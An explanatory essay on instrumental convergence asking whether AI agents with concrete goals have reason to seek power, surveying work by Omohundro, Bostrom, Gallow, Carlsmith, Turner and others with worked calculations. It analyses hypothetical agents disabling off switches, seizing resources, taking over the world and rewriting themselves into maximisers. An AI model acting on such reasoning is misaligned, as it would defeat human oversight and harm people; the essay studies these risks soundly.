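# Do AI agents with concrete goals have reason to seek power?

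## What the convergence claim says, and what makes a goal concrete

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with widely different final goals will tend to pursue the same means. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it wants because it helps achieve a final goal. For example, a person who wants a house and a person who wants to travel round the world may both spend years saving money. Researchers who worry about advanced AI apply this thesis to artificial agents. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) describes these roughly as AI systems that have goals and beliefs about the outside world and do whatever they believe will best serve those goals.

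If the convergence thesis is right, an observer can predict, without knowing an agent's final goal, that it will try to stay in operation, collect resources and gain power, possibly at the expense of people. Critics answer that gaining power takes time and effort and carries risk, so an agent with a definite job may do better by working on it directly. Both sides use "power" and "goal" loosely, and defining those words precisely settles some of the disagreement, but not all of it.

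### The chess robot and the digits of π

Steve Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, which he presented at a conference in March 2008, set out to show that a machine with a harmless goal can still be harmful. He argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless something counteracts them. His running example is a chess robot. He restated the argument in *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), where he introduced the robot as "a simple autonomous system with a concrete goal". Its goal is to win as many games as possible against good players.

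Omohundro argues from what would help or hurt the robot's chess. The robot can't win games if it is unplugged, so it has reason to stop anyone from unplugging it. It will play less chess if someone rewrites its goal to include checkers, so it has reason to protect the goal. It also has reason to get faster hardware, which would find better moves, and money, which would buy chess books and tutors. Its goal gives it no reason to avoid breaking into computers or robbing banks to get them. Better search algorithms take effort to develop once and then help in every later game. Omohundro never assumes that the robot fears death or enjoys being rich. *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016) later condensed the self-protection step into one line.

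The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the convergence thesis its standard wording in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He paired it with the orthogonality thesis, which says that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. Nobody can therefore infer an agent's final goals from its intelligence, but an observer may be able to predict the means it will use to pursue them, and Bostrom lists five.

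- Self-preservation: if the goal lies in the future, an agent that is still around in the future can work on it.
- Goal preservation: an agent whose goals have changed will work on the new ones, and the old ones will suffer.
- Cognitive enhancement: better reasoning and more information lead to better decisions.
- Better technology: it turns the same inputs into more of whatever the agent values.
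- Resources: matter, energy, space and time can serve almost any project.

Bostrom attaches conditions to these, and later retellings tend to drop them. A software agent that can copy itself may care little whether one particular copy survives. An agent with reliable expert advice has less need of its own intelligence. His example is the sea squirt, whose larva digests part of its own brain after settling on a rock. New technology has to be useful enough to justify the resources spent on getting it and learning to use it, and agents that can't gather resources easily may often find that gathering more isn't worth the effort. He also lists situations in which an agent would deliberately change its own goals, for instance to become a trustworthy partner in a deal. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, a 2025 paper, goes further and disputes that instrumental rationality requires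 goal preservation at all.

Bostrom closes the paper with the example of an agent whose only final goal is to calculate the decimals of π. This goal is about as specific as a goal can be, and the agent bears humans no ill will. But π has infinitely many digits, and more computers would let the agent calculate more of them. Bostrom argues that in many situations it would therefore have reason to acquire unlimited physical resources and to eliminate threats to itself. Humans might be threats, and their bodies are physical resources. The agent would cooperate with people for as long as that produced more digits than destroying them would. The claim about unlimited resources also assumes that acquiring them takes very little effort. Bostrom has in mind a superintelligence with no serious rivals that could launch one self-copying space probe and leave the probe and its copies to gather the resources.

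### Two claims in one sentence

In his definition, Bostrom writes that attaining certain things "would increase the chances of the agent's goal being realized" across many goals and situations, "implying" that many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. J. Dmitri Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, and David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, both separate this into two claims. Applied to power, the value claim is that having power would help with most goals, and the pursuit claim is that agents with most goals will in fact seek it. Any forecast about what AI systems will do depends on the pursuit claim.

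The value claim is easy to grant, and on some definitions of power it is trivial. If "power" means the ability to pursue one's ends effectively at no cost, then of course power is useful. Gallow observes that cost-free birthday candles are useful too, but nobody concludes from this that future robots will carry them.

Getting from there to the pursuit claim takes facts that the value claim leaves out. Being a billionaire might help Gallow with his ends, but he isn't at all likely to try to become one, because he doesn't value the wealth more than the time it would take to secure it, and he might well fail. Thorstad's example works differently. Money would serve many of his goals, and he still wouldn't rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. Gallow's point is about price and applies to any agent, including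 one that cares only about π. Thorstad's point applies only to agents that have more than one goal. (He also identifies a third and stronger claim, about agents seeking power to a catastrophic degree.)

A natural objection is that a superintelligence could gain power so easily that the downsides of seeking it would stop mattering. Gallow replies that a downside is something an agent doesn't want, so anyone who calls the downsides small has already assumed something about the agent's desires. That seems only partly right, because a more capable agent will usually get a given resource faster and fail less often, whatever it wants. But how much the remaining delay and risk matter does depend on its goal.

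Joe Carlsmith, in a 2025 essay from his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, compares an agent's best plan for grabbing power with its best plan that doesn't involve grabbing power. The choice depends on how good the second plan already is, how much the agent values the power it would win, how much it dislikes what it would have to do to win it, how likely it is to succeed, and how bad failure would be. An earlier version, *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, adds that the agent must want the specific kind of power it could actually get. For example, someone who would happily accept a flourishing kingdom may not want one that could be won only with nuclear weapons.

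### Expected utility, Markov decision processes and discounting

The usual tool for such comparisons is expected utility, the average value of an action's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Carlsmith gives the example of an employee who could hack her company's payment system for about $10 million, with a 50% chance of success and a life on the run afterwards. Suppose that keeping her job is worth 60 to her, getting away with the money is worth 100 (after subtracting for the lying and life on the run), and failure is worth 0. Theft then has an expected utility of 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 0 = 50, so she keeps her job. With a 70% chance of success, it has an expected utility of 70, so she steals. The value claim holds in both cases because the money is worth the same to her, but the pursuit claim holds only in the second.

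In general form, an agent prefers action *a* to action *b* when

$$V(\pi_a \mid h) > V(\pi_b \mid h),$$

where *h* is everything that has happened so far, π is here a policy (a rule for choosing actions) rather than the number, and *V* is the policy's expected utility. The two policies start with *a* and *b* and then continue by the same rule. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), which sets the comparison out this way, points out that it has to include the costs of both choices, and that winning it shows only that *a* beats *b*. An argument that gathering resources beats sitting idle therefore leaves open whether it beats doing the task.

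Whether real AI systems maximise expected utility is a separate question. Omohundro argued in his 2008 talk on the paper that sufficiently powerful systems will come close, because agents with inconsistent preferences waste resources. For example, someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will keep driving from one to the next. Tarsney uses expected utility maximisation as a working definition of instrumental rationality but is sceptical of arguments that optimisation pushes every agent towards it.

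Most of the mathematical results on power use a more specialised model, the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, the actions available to the agent in each state, and a reward attached to each state. The agent tries to collect as much reward as it can over time. The next state depends only on the present state and action. A board game nearly fits this description, because the effect of a move depends on the position and hardly at all on how the players reached it.

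Rewards that come later usually count for less. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, so a reward *t* steps away counts for γ<sup>*t*</sup> of its full value. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away keeps about 35% of its value; with γ = 0.99, it keeps about 90%. An agent with γ near 1 is patient, so it can give up some reward now to get more later. Bostrom names steep discounting as one reason why even an agent without rivals might leave a technology undeveloped. Tarsney points out that the model treats every goal as a running total of rewards, which is a substantive assumption about what the agent wants.

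### Three things that go by the name of power

Tarsney notes that Omohundro's and Bostrom's papers make little explicit use of the concept of power. Later writers grouped survival, resources and the rest under the word "power", which caused some confusion. Levinstein and Rushing (2023), in *Robustness and Resource Control*, distinguish three meanings of the word.

Resource control is command over things and people that matter to humans, such as money, energy and institutions. It is the kind of power that people fear losing to machines. The President of the United States has a lot of it. Control of one of Jupiter's moons wouldn't count, however useful it might be to some agent, because humanity's fate doesn't depend on it.

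Goal-robust power is the ability to reach one fixed goal even if circumstances change. Suppose two travellers take the same bus to the airport, and only one can pay for a taxi if the bus breaks down. She has more goal-robust power than the other traveller, and her money matters only because it lets her change her plan. What gives an agent this kind of power depends on the goal; money, for example, does little for someone who wants to become a Catholic monk.

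An agent has goal-agnostic power when it is in a position to achieve many different goals, as judged by someone who doesn't know which goal it has. A stranger offered an easy $10 million would probably take it, whatever his goals. It is much harder to predict whether he would accept the presidency, since the job would get in the way of playing professional baseball or living quietly. The presidency therefore ranks at the very top for resource control but only moderately for goal-agnostic power. The theorems about power-seeking use an exact measure of this third sense of power.

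Levinstein and Rushing think it is predictable that a capable agent with a distant goal will seek goal-robust power, but much less clear that it will seek resource control. An argument that an agent will seek goal-robust power does not justify a warning about resource control unless it also shows that, for the goal in question, controlling what humans need is the most robust plan available.

### What makes a goal concrete

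Omohundro called the chess robot's goal concrete, though no number of victories would complete it. A critic who says that an agent with a concrete goal should just carry it out is probably imagining something more like an errand. "Concrete" covers at least four properties: the goal's content is specific, the agent can finish it, it is near in time, and known steps lead to it. A goal can have some of these properties without the others.

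| Goal | Specific | Can be finished | Near in time | Known steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win as many chess games as possible | Yes | No | No | Partly |
| Calculate decimals of π for ever | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Get a job in tech | Fairly | Yes | No | No |
| Finish a coding task in ten minutes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Usually |
| Make a sandwich from ingredients at home | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Giving a goal specific content does almost nothing by itself to weaken the case for seeking power, as the π agent shows, but it does narrow down which kinds of power are useful. A doctorate in finance, for example, helps with making money but not with landing a part in a Hollywood film. A forecaster who knows the specific goal can also work out what would serve it, instead of relying on what would serve most goals.

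If an agent can finish its goal, there is a limit to how much extra resources can help. Levinstein and Rushing expect an agent to want even survival, the most widely useful item on Bostrom's list, only until it has fully achieved its goal. It is harder to say whether an agent can ever be sure enough that it has finished.

Nearness in time matters because the agent needs time both to get power and to use it. In Carlsmith's example, an agent has a coding task due in ten minutes. Hacking into a lot of extra computing power might help in principle, but there may be no time to do it. The same deadline restrains a faster agent less. Carlsmith thinks many of the tasks that people want from AI are short enough to give little reason for large-scale power-seeking, though helping a company grow over five years may not be. A deadline differs from a low discount factor γ because it makes later rewards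 worthless to the agent instead of just shrinking their value.

Knowing the steps to a goal removes the need for goal-robust power in particular. Someone with bread and cheese in the kitchen knows every step to making a sandwich and has little reason to prepare for surprises. She can take direct action, which in this dispute means following the known steps without first acquiring resources, abilities or options. Someone who wants a job in tech can't know every step in advance, so she first gets a computer science degree, which will still be useful if Netflix goes bankrupt or Python falls out of fashion.

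## When acting directly beats gathering power first

In the clearest example of direct action, Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia whose only goal is to deliver someone a quart of milk from the grocery store as soon as possible. She doesn't need to improve her mind, develop advanced technology or hoard resources to do this, and doing any of those things would delay the delivery. So gathering power would be irrational for her because it would take too much time, which is also why Gallow doesn't try to become a billionaire.

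This case strongly favours critics of the convergence thesis. The store sells milk, Sia can get there without help, and she wants the milk "as soon as possible", so every minute of preparation counts against her goal. Gallow makes a similar point about an agent that wants to calculate the digits of π and has to choose between carrying on and taking a break to repurpose humanity's atoms. He warns against ignoring the possibility that she would rather keep calculating. If she wants as many digits as possible in the end, a break that brings in more computers will probably gain her more digits than it loses, but if she wants to be calculating at every moment, no number of computers can make up for the break.

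### The break-even point

A small calculation shows how far the argument extends beyond milk. Suppose an agent can start on its task now and succeed with probability $p_0$. Or it can first spend $k$ minutes gathering tools, money or information, which raises its chance of success to $p_1$. Each minute of delay multiplies the value of success by the discount factor γ. If the task itself takes equally long either way, preparing has the higher expected utility when

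$$p_1\gamma^k > p_0, \quad\text{or equivalently}\quad k < \frac{\ln(p_1/p_0)}{-\ln\gamma}.$$

The table gives the longest preparation that would be worth making for an easy task and a hard one, at three levels of patience.

| Effect of preparing | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy task: success rises from 0.95 to 0.99 | 0.4 minutes | 4 minutes | 41 minutes |
| Hard task: success rises from 0.10 to 0.60 | 17 minutes | 178 minutes | 30 hours |

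With γ = 0.99, success loses half its value in a little over an hour. An agent that discounts the future this steeply would spend four minutes preparing for the easy task, which is enough time to check the store's opening hours but not to build a business. It would spend almost three hours preparing for the hard task.

The gap between the two rows comes from the ratio of $p_1$ to $p_0$. An agent that already has a 95% chance of success can't improve it by more than about a twentieth, so even perfect preparation would be worth only five minutes to it at γ = 0.99. An agent with a 10% chance could multiply it by up to ten. The time limit grows slowly, though, because it depends on the logarithm of the ratio. If the agent had a one-in-a-million chance of succeeding directly and preparation would make success certain, it would still give up only about 23 hours. An agent this impatient has no use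 for a plan that takes years to bring it to power, however hard its task is. (How much a very fast machine could acquire in 23 hours is another matter.)

As γ approaches 1, the pressure to act soon disappears. A perfectly patient agent with a 95% chance of delivering the milk would spend a century raising it to 96% if the customer's order still stood. So the milk errand favors direct action because it is easy and urgent, and the case for acting directly would be much weaker if the customer only wanted the milk eventually.

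The inequality doesn't depend on how specific the goal is, and a specific goal can be very hard. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) describes the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky's speculation that a machine built to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unproved conjecture about prime numbers, might decide to consume the Earth to build supercomputers that could search for proofs more efficiently. The machine would be finished once it proved this one theorem. But if its chance of finding a proof with the computers it already has is low, and it doesn't mind waiting, it belongs in the bottom right of the table or beyond.

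A more capable agent can gather the same resources in less time, which makes $k$ smaller and favours preparing. It is also more likely to succeed without them, which raises $p_0$ and favours starting at once. Forecasters will overestimate how often capable agents seek power if they consider only the first effect, and underestimate it if they consider only the second.

Someone may also stop the agent for good while it prepares. Let $q$ be the chance that this doesn't happen. Preparing is then better than acting directly if $q\,p_1\gamma^k > p_0$. For the easy task, a 5% risk of being stopped is enough to make preparing a mistake, even if it takes no time. For the hard task, an agent that could prepare instantly would accept a risk of up to 83%, because it would probably fail anyway if it acted directly. Agents therefore have the strongest reason to take risks for power when their direct options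 are poor.

### Preparation that saves time

The calculation assumed that preparing doesn't make the task quicker, but it often does. If the grocery store is an hour away on foot, and Sia can find a bicycle in five minutes and ride there in fifteen, she will get there forty minutes sooner by preparing first. The delay that matters is the time spent preparing minus the time it saves later. When this is negative, even the most impatient agent should prepare, as long as doing so doesn't lower its chance of success.

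A reader commenting on an online draft of Gallow's *Instrumental Convergence?* made a more ambitious version of this objection. The reader described a world that consists of a thousand numbers and lasts for a million time steps. At each step, the agent can either change one of the numbers by 0.01 or improve its technology, after which it can change a number by 0.1 per step.

An agent that can move a number by 0.01 per step needs 100 steps to move it by 1. If it first spends one step on an improvement that makes it ten times as fast, it needs 11 steps in total. But if it only has to move the number by 0.01, it can do so in one step and has no reason to improve first. An agent with enough useful work to fill all of its million steps could spend almost 900,000 of them on the improvement and still get more done, because it would work ten times as fast in the remaining steps.

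The reader concluded that most agents in such a world would improve their technology early. Gallow replied that he wasn't at all confident what an agent with randomly selected desires would do. More of the available plans begin with the improvement, but the results of those plans may be harder to predict, and he found biases in both directions. The question is easier for an agent with one known goal, because the answer depends mainly on how much work the goal involves. An agent with a large job will buy better tools even if it is in a hurry, while an agent with a very small job won't. Neither has a reason to keep collecting equipment once it stops saving time.

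### College and trade school

An agent may also pass up power it could easily gain, because that power wouldn't help it reach its goal. In *Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence* (2019), the AI researcher Alexander Turner, writing as TurnTrout, illustrates this with a student choosing between two schools. College leads to either of two careers. Trade school leads to a third, and its graduates can still go on to college. Trade school therefore keeps all three careers open, so the student has more power there by Turner's measure, which doesn't depend on the student's particular goal.

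Now suppose each career is equally likely to be the one the student wants most. Two of the three careers require college, so two thirds of the possible students should go straight there. Trade school offers the most options, but it would only delay their careers.

Patience doesn't help here as it did in the milk example. If each stage takes one time step, a student who wants a college career gets it after two steps by the direct route, for a value of γ², and after three by way of trade school, for a value of γ³. No γ below 1 makes the detour worthwhile, because it doesn't improve the student's chance of getting the career. It might if the college could reject the student, since spare options are worth more when plans can fail. In Levinstein and Rushing's terms, trade school gives this student more goal-agnostic power but no more goal-robust power.

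Turner wrote the post to correct how he had interpreted his own published theorem about power-seeking, after two other researchers, Rohin Shah and Vanessa Kosoy, noticed a problem. Shah suggested the college story. Turner concedes that it rules out any theorem that agents head for the future states with the most resources or power. "Sometimes states with high power are just too out-of-the-way," he writes, and the best course depends on where the agent starts. He still thought there was a good chance of proving a weaker claim, that an agent tends to move from wherever it is towards states that give it more control over the future, and he went on to prove further theorems.

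The example still gives the convergence thesis some support, because most of the students choose college, which leaves more than one option open. But the two-thirds figure depends entirely on which schools lead to which careers. If trade school led to two careers and college to one, two thirds of the students would start at trade school. If every career required a year of trade school, all of them would go. Agents take the route with more options when it leads to what they want, so we can't settle the argument without knowing something about which routes lead to which goals.

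In a comment under the post, Turner distinguishes two kinds of short-sightedness. One is a low discount factor, which makes an agent care less about later rewards and so favours acting directly. The other is an inability to plan more than a few steps ahead. An agent with this second limitation may care a great deal about the distant future but be unable to work out the direct route to what it wants there. Turner agrees that gaining power is a good rule of thumb for such an agent.

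### When resources pay for themselves

Benson-Tilsen and Soares set out to prove the opposite, that an agent has good reason to collect resources almost regardless of its goals. Their model divides the universe into a finite number of regions. At each time step the agent chooses an action for every region at once, and each region's next state depends only on its present state and the action taken there. The agent has a pool of resources and can commit some to each region, keeping the rest in the pool. The resources committed to a region determine which actions the agent can take there, and those actions may use them up, return them or produce new ones. "Resources" is meant broadly and includes machines, techniques and whatever the agent needs to reach a distant region.

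The agent's utility depends on the state of each region when the agent stops:

$$U(s) = \sum_i U_i(s_i),$$

where $s_i$ is the final state of region *i*. The agent knows what every plan would lead to and chooses one with the highest total. If $U_i$ is the same for every state of a region, the agent is indifferent to that region, and anything it does there is purely a means to something elsewhere.

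Benson-Tilsen and Soares's main concept is the "cheap lunch", a plan for one region that always gives back the resources it uses and at some point yields extra. It is meant to represent actions like building solar panels, which takes a lot of energy at first but yields more later. They prove three theorems about such plans.

1. If the agent is indifferent to a region, and a cheap lunch there uses only resources that its best plan leaves idle, then at least one best plan includes gathering resources in that region. Another best plan may leave the region alone.
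2. If the resources from that region would let the agent do better elsewhere than it could without any extra resources, then every best plan includes gathering some of them.
3. The same holds for an agent that cares about the region, as long as the gain elsewhere is large enough. If $u$ is the best result it can get elsewhere without extra resources, $u'$ is the result it can get with them, and $\Delta u$ is the most that the region's own state could matter to it, the condition is $u' > u + \Delta u$.

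The last condition is another break-even inequality, but without probabilities or a discount factor. Strictly, it guarantees only that the agent performs at least one action that produces resources. The conclusion that the agent takes almost all of a region's resources comes from a toy example called the Bit Universe.

Each region of the Bit Universe contains the same number of bits, each of which is 0, 1 or X (disorder). The agent wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about. At each step, in each region, it can burn a 0 or a 1, which permanently turns the bit into an X and yields one unit of energy. It can also spend one unit of energy to switch a bit between 0 and 1.

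In a universe with just two regions of three bits each, suppose an agent wants as many 1s as possible in region A, which contains 0, 0, 0, and is indifferent to region H, which contains 1, 0, 1. If it leaves H alone, it has to burn one bit in A to switch another, and it ends up with a single 1. If it burns all three bits in H, it can switch every bit in A and end up with three. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove more generally that if there are enough 0s elsewhere, every best plan burns all the bits in H, or all but one. An agent that does care about H will also interfere with it, turning the bits there into 1s or burning them, with at most one 0 left over.

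They then suppose that humans live in H. People have complicated preferences that are unlikely to match the agent's, so they would probably dislike what it did to the region, whether it drained the region's resources or remade the region. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, replies that the designers choose how much weight the agent gives to H and could easily make it large. Resources would then flow into the region. This reply answers the worry about draining better than the worry about remaking. An agent that puts a very high weight on the number of 1s in H will fill it with 1s, which is good for the people living there only if they want 1s.

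Thorstad also finds the theorems unsurprising, noting that he cares little about the welfare of coffee beans and grinds them up every morning. Benson-Tilsen and Soares more or less agree, saying that the results will seem trivial to anyone who already finds Omohundro's argument obvious. The model is useful mainly because it shows what has to be true for the argument to work.

### "There is plenty of energy elsewhere"

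A common objection to Omohundro and Bostrom is that the universe is full of resources, so a powerful AI system would not need to compete with people for Earth's. Benson-Tilsen and Soares attribute a version of this to the physicist Frank Tipler. They accept that the asteroid belt may be a better place for solar panels, but in their model the agent can collect resources in both places, so this gives it no reason to leave Earth alone. To show that the agent would spare Earth, a critic has to prove that stripping the planet would use more resources than it yielded.

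They think this would be hard to show. Each square metre of land receives on the order of 10 million joules of sunlight a day (a little under 3 kilowatt-hours), and the average square metre holds about ten times that as chemical energy in plants and other living matter. Humans already extract a surplus from the Earth with much cruder methods than a superintelligence would have.

They give a similar answer to writers who expect intelligent machines to cooperate because trade is useful. Their agent trades only when trade brings in more than taking the resources by force would. They think it is reasonable to expect cooperation on this basis as long as the machine isn't much more powerful than the whole human race. They answer the objection that nobody can predict a superintelligence at all with a comparison to chess, where someone playing a vastly stronger program can't predict its next move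 but can be very confident about who will win.

The answer about energy is convincing if the agent can work in every region at once without slowing down in any of them, as it can in the model. But a real agent with a limited number of computers has to choose between using them to plan an asteroid mine and using them to calculate π. This is the same tradeoff that counts against preparation in Gallow's examples. A software agent that can copy itself comes closer to the model, but it first has to get computers for its copies to run on.

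### Slow or costly extraction

If gathering resources uses up more than it yields, the theorems don't apply. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge this, saying that their agent strips resources from a region it doesn't care about when doing so brings a net gain.

Slow extraction is a less obvious problem. Only the final state counts in the model, so milk delivered at nine in the morning is worth the same as milk delivered at midnight. The agent also faces no deadline in the Bit Universe. When a plan would leave usable bits unburned, the proof simply adds more steps to the end of it. (Thorstad restates the model with utility added up over all time steps, which would give delay a cost, but in the original only the last state matters.)

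In the two-region example, burning all of H takes four steps, while leaving it alone takes two. If each step multiplied the agent's final score by γ, burning H would be better for any γ above about 0.58, so only an extremely impatient agent would leave it alone. But if each burn in H took ten steps instead of one, the whole plan would take 31 steps and would be better than leaving H alone only for γ above about 0.96.

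The definition of a cheap lunch is also stricter than the solar panel example suggests, because the plan has to return what it uses at every time step. Panels that take a year to generate the energy used to make them don't qualify, unless a single time step in the model lasts a year. The proofs rely on the agent never running short in the meantime, but an agent that has put its energy into panels may be unable to do something else that its best plan requires.

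Even if Sia could extract resources instantly, she has no positive reason in the model to gather them when she can already deliver the milk with what she has. Extra resources can't improve the result once delivery is certain, so the condition in the second theorem fails. Only the first theorem still applies, and under it gathering resources is as good as not gathering them. If delay is even slightly bad, going straight to the store is better.

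Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge other limits. Their model assumes that the agent can find the best plan, which makes it more or less omniscient, and they don't claim to know when a more limited system would start to behave the same way. They do expect a sufficiently powerful system to strip the same regions of resources if it could work out how. Their agent also stands outside the universe it acts on, which makes self-preservation awkward to represent, and the model can handle rivals only if the agent can predict what they will do. Tarsney thinks that results resting on such substantial assumptions about the environment can give only limited support to a thesis about a wide range of goals and situations. That seems right for the thesis as Bostrom worded it, but it leaves open the narrower claim that agents with large, long-term goals will gather whatever resources they can easily get.

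How easily an agent can get power may matter more than anything else. Carlsmith points out that much of the classic literature concerns a superintelligence that could take over the world very easily and in many different ways. Such an agent hardly needs to worry about failing, and if it objects to one route to power, it can probably find another. It then needs only some advantage from taking over, compared with its best alternative. In the break-even calculation, $q$, the chance that the takeover succeeds, is close to 1, and $k$, the time it takes, is close to 0, so a very small improvement in the agent's chance of achieving its goal is enough. For an errand, though, $k$ would have to be very close to 0. If Sia has a 95% chance of delivering the milk, ruling the world would raise it to 99%, and the discount factor γ is 0.99 per minute, then taking over is worthwhile only if it takes less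 than about four minutes.

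## Goals that can be finished

Sia's errand is easy and urgent, and it is finished once the milk arrives. The best-known example of a goal that can be finished is fetching coffee. The computer scientist Stuart Russell uses it to make the same point about survival that Omohundro made with the chess robot: "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead" (quoted in Elliott Thornley's *The shutdown problem*). In Scientific American, Russell wrote that a robot whose only instruction was to fetch coffee would have a strong incentive to disable its off switch, or even to exterminate anyone who might interfere.

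In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) accept the argument but point out that survival helps this robot only until it has fetched the coffee. They worry more about "broadly-scoped" goals, which apply over long periods, on large scales or to many kinds of task.

Suppose the trip takes ten minutes, with a 2% chance that someone will switch the robot off before it finishes. Disabling the switch can raise its chance of success by at most two percentage points, so it should leave the switch alone if there is more than a 2% risk that someone will notice the tampering and stop it. Now suppose another robot wants to deliver as many cups as possible, with the same ten minutes and the same 2% risk for each cup. With a working switch, it will deliver 49 cups on average before someone turns it off. If it disables the switch, it could work nonstop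 for ten years and deliver more than 500,000. This robot should tamper with the switch even if the attempt has a 99.9% chance of getting it shut off immediately.

An agent whose goal can be finished therefore has much less reason to seek power, but some reason remains. The errand robot still has reason to disable its off switch if it can do so quickly and safely, but it has no reason to do anything that would help only after the coffee arrives.

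### Ten paperclips and a lingering doubt

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom argues that even a goal with an end point can lead an agent to use unlimited resources. He imagines an AI that only has to make a million paperclips. It relies on its senses to tell whether it has made them, and they could be wrong, so a sensible agent would "never assign exactly zero probability" to the possibility that it has failed. It would therefore go on making paperclips. It might also build a huge computer to think about obscure ways in which it could have gone wrong. *Superintelligence 12* (2014), Katja Grace's reading-group guide to the book, gives a version with ten paperclips, in which becoming more certain is always worth more to the agent than stopping.

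Once an agent has probably achieved its goal, further checking may be worth very little. If the agent is 99% sure that it has succeeded, a check that would find and repair nine out of ten possible failures raises its chance of success to 99.9%, so the check is worth 0.009 of the goal's value. The agent should stop if the drawbacks of checking outweigh that gain. If every further check also catches nine tenths of the remaining failures, each is worth a tenth as much as the one before.

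| Check | Chance of success afterwards | Gain, as a share of the goal's value |
|---|---|---|
| First | 99.9% | 0.009 |
| Second | 99.99% | 0.0009 |
| Third | 99.999% | 0.00009 |
| Seventh | 99.9999999% | 0.000000009 |

If the agent loses a billionth of the goal's value with each check, it will stop after the seventh. Even with all the resources in the universe, all the checks it could make are together worth at most 0.01 of the goal's value.

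These gains come from the repairs. A recount alone doesn't make the agent more confident on average, because it will usually confirm that the paperclips are there but will sometimes show that one is missing. The recount is useful because the agent can then replace the missing one. A giant computer that only measured the agent's doubts more precisely would therefore be no use to an agent that wants paperclips.

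Still, Bostrom's argument is stronger than the table makes it look. An agent that wants only to make ten paperclips doesn't mind using up electricity or other people's property. Delay was a strong reason not to prepare for the milk errand, but it hardly matters once the paperclips probably exist. The agent also has little to lose by trying to seize a data centre. If someone destroys the agent for trying, it has still made its paperclips and loses only the chance to do safer checks. It will therefore do the safer checks first and turn to the data centre when it runs out of them.

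The exact wording of the goal matters. An agent that wants ten paperclips to exist at the end of the year can lose them, since angry people might melt them down. If it sees only a one-in-a-billion chance of failing, it should reject any scheme that is more likely than that to provoke people into melting them down.

Bostrom's argument therefore works only if the agent gives no weight, or almost none, to effort and risk. An agent with a single goal and nothing to lose meets this condition by default. John Danaher, who summarised the argument for the IEET, a think tank, wrote that he didn't know what to make of it, because it is hard to decide how outlandish a possibility can be before we should ignore it. The arithmetic suggests that an outlandish possibility will move an agent only if acting on it would sacrifice nothing else the agent cares about.

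### Capping the utility function

Designers could try to limit an agent in several ways, and people often call all of them "satisficing", or settling for something good enough. One way is to cap the agent's utility function, so that it values nine paperclips as much as nine trillion.

Armstrong (2011), in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, points out that an agent with a cap is still a maximiser. It has no use for nine trillion paperclips, but it tries to maximise its chance of having nine, and he expects it to "obsessively count the ones it has already". The cap removes the reason to gather resources for more output but leaves the reason that Bostrom described. It is still a big improvement. An agent without a cap might make a billion times as many paperclips by seizing a steelworks, while a capped agent that is already 99% sure of success can raise its chance by only one percentage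 point, which quite a small drawback would outweigh.

A reader of Armstrong's post suggested a utility function that drops back to zero if the agent expects to have too many paperclips. This would give the agent a reason not to overshoot, but the agent would still have a reason to make sure it had the right number.

### Satisficers

Armstrong uses "satisficer" for an agent that is content once its expected utility reaches a threshold. With a threshold of nine paperclips, it can stop without a recount when it is 90% sure that it has made ten, because 0.9 × 10 = 9. Bostrom considers a similar agent that only has to be 95% sure of success, and replies that it would not necessarily reach 95% in a way people would find sensible.

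Suppose a satisficer needs a 95% chance of success and has two plans: bending wire at its workbench, which has a 97% chance of working, and taking over a factory, which has a 99.9% chance. A maximiser prefers the factory. The satisficer finds both plans acceptable, so it has no reason to prefer either. Its choice depends on something that the definition of a satisficer leaves out, such as the order in which it thinks of plans or a rule for breaking ties. If it picks an acceptable plan at random, the chance that it seeks power depends on how many of the acceptable plans involve doing so. Turner later proved a theorem about this.

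If the workbench plan has only a 90% chance of working, the satisficer is no longer indifferent, because taking over the factory is then its only acceptable plan. A satisficer with a demanding threshold therefore behaves much like a maximiser, and whether a threshold is demanding depends on how hard the task is.

Satisficers can also be content with terrible gambles. Another of Armstrong's readers imagined a plan with a 1 in 10<sup>100</sup> chance of producing 10<sup>101</sup> paperclips, and otherwise none. If *x* is the number of paperclips, the satisficer and the capped agent value this plan at

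$$\min(\mathbb{E}[x],\,9) = 9 \quad\text{and}\quad \mathbb{E}[\min(x,\,9)] = 9\times 10^{-100}.$$

The plan produces ten paperclips on average, so the satisficer can adopt it and stop looking for others, though the capped agent would strongly prefer to make nine paperclips.

Armstrong's main argument is that a satisficer may turn itself into a maximiser. A maximiser always takes the action with the highest expected utility, and a satisficer sometimes doesn't, so replacing the satisficer with a maximiser yields at least as much expected utility. If the satisficer would need a complicated plan to reach its threshold, it could rewrite itself as a maximiser and leave the planning to its new self. Armstrong concludes that we should assume satisficers are as likely to be dangerous as maximisers, unless their designers have carefully banned every variant of this self-modification.

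Several readers objected that a satisficer whose expected utility is already high enough has no reason to change. One reader, BruceyB, gave a case in which it would have to. Sally the Satisficer needs an expected nine paperclips and goes on a game show that begins with a coin toss. If she loses the toss she gets eight paperclips, and if she wins she can take nine or turn them down and get ten. Sally knows she would accept the nine, so she expects ½ × 8 + ½ × 9 = 8.5, which isn't enough. A maximiser would hold out for the ten and expect exactly nine, so Sally rewrites herself as one. She could avoid this by choosing her whole strategy in advance and sticking to it, but then she would be acting like a maximiser anyway.

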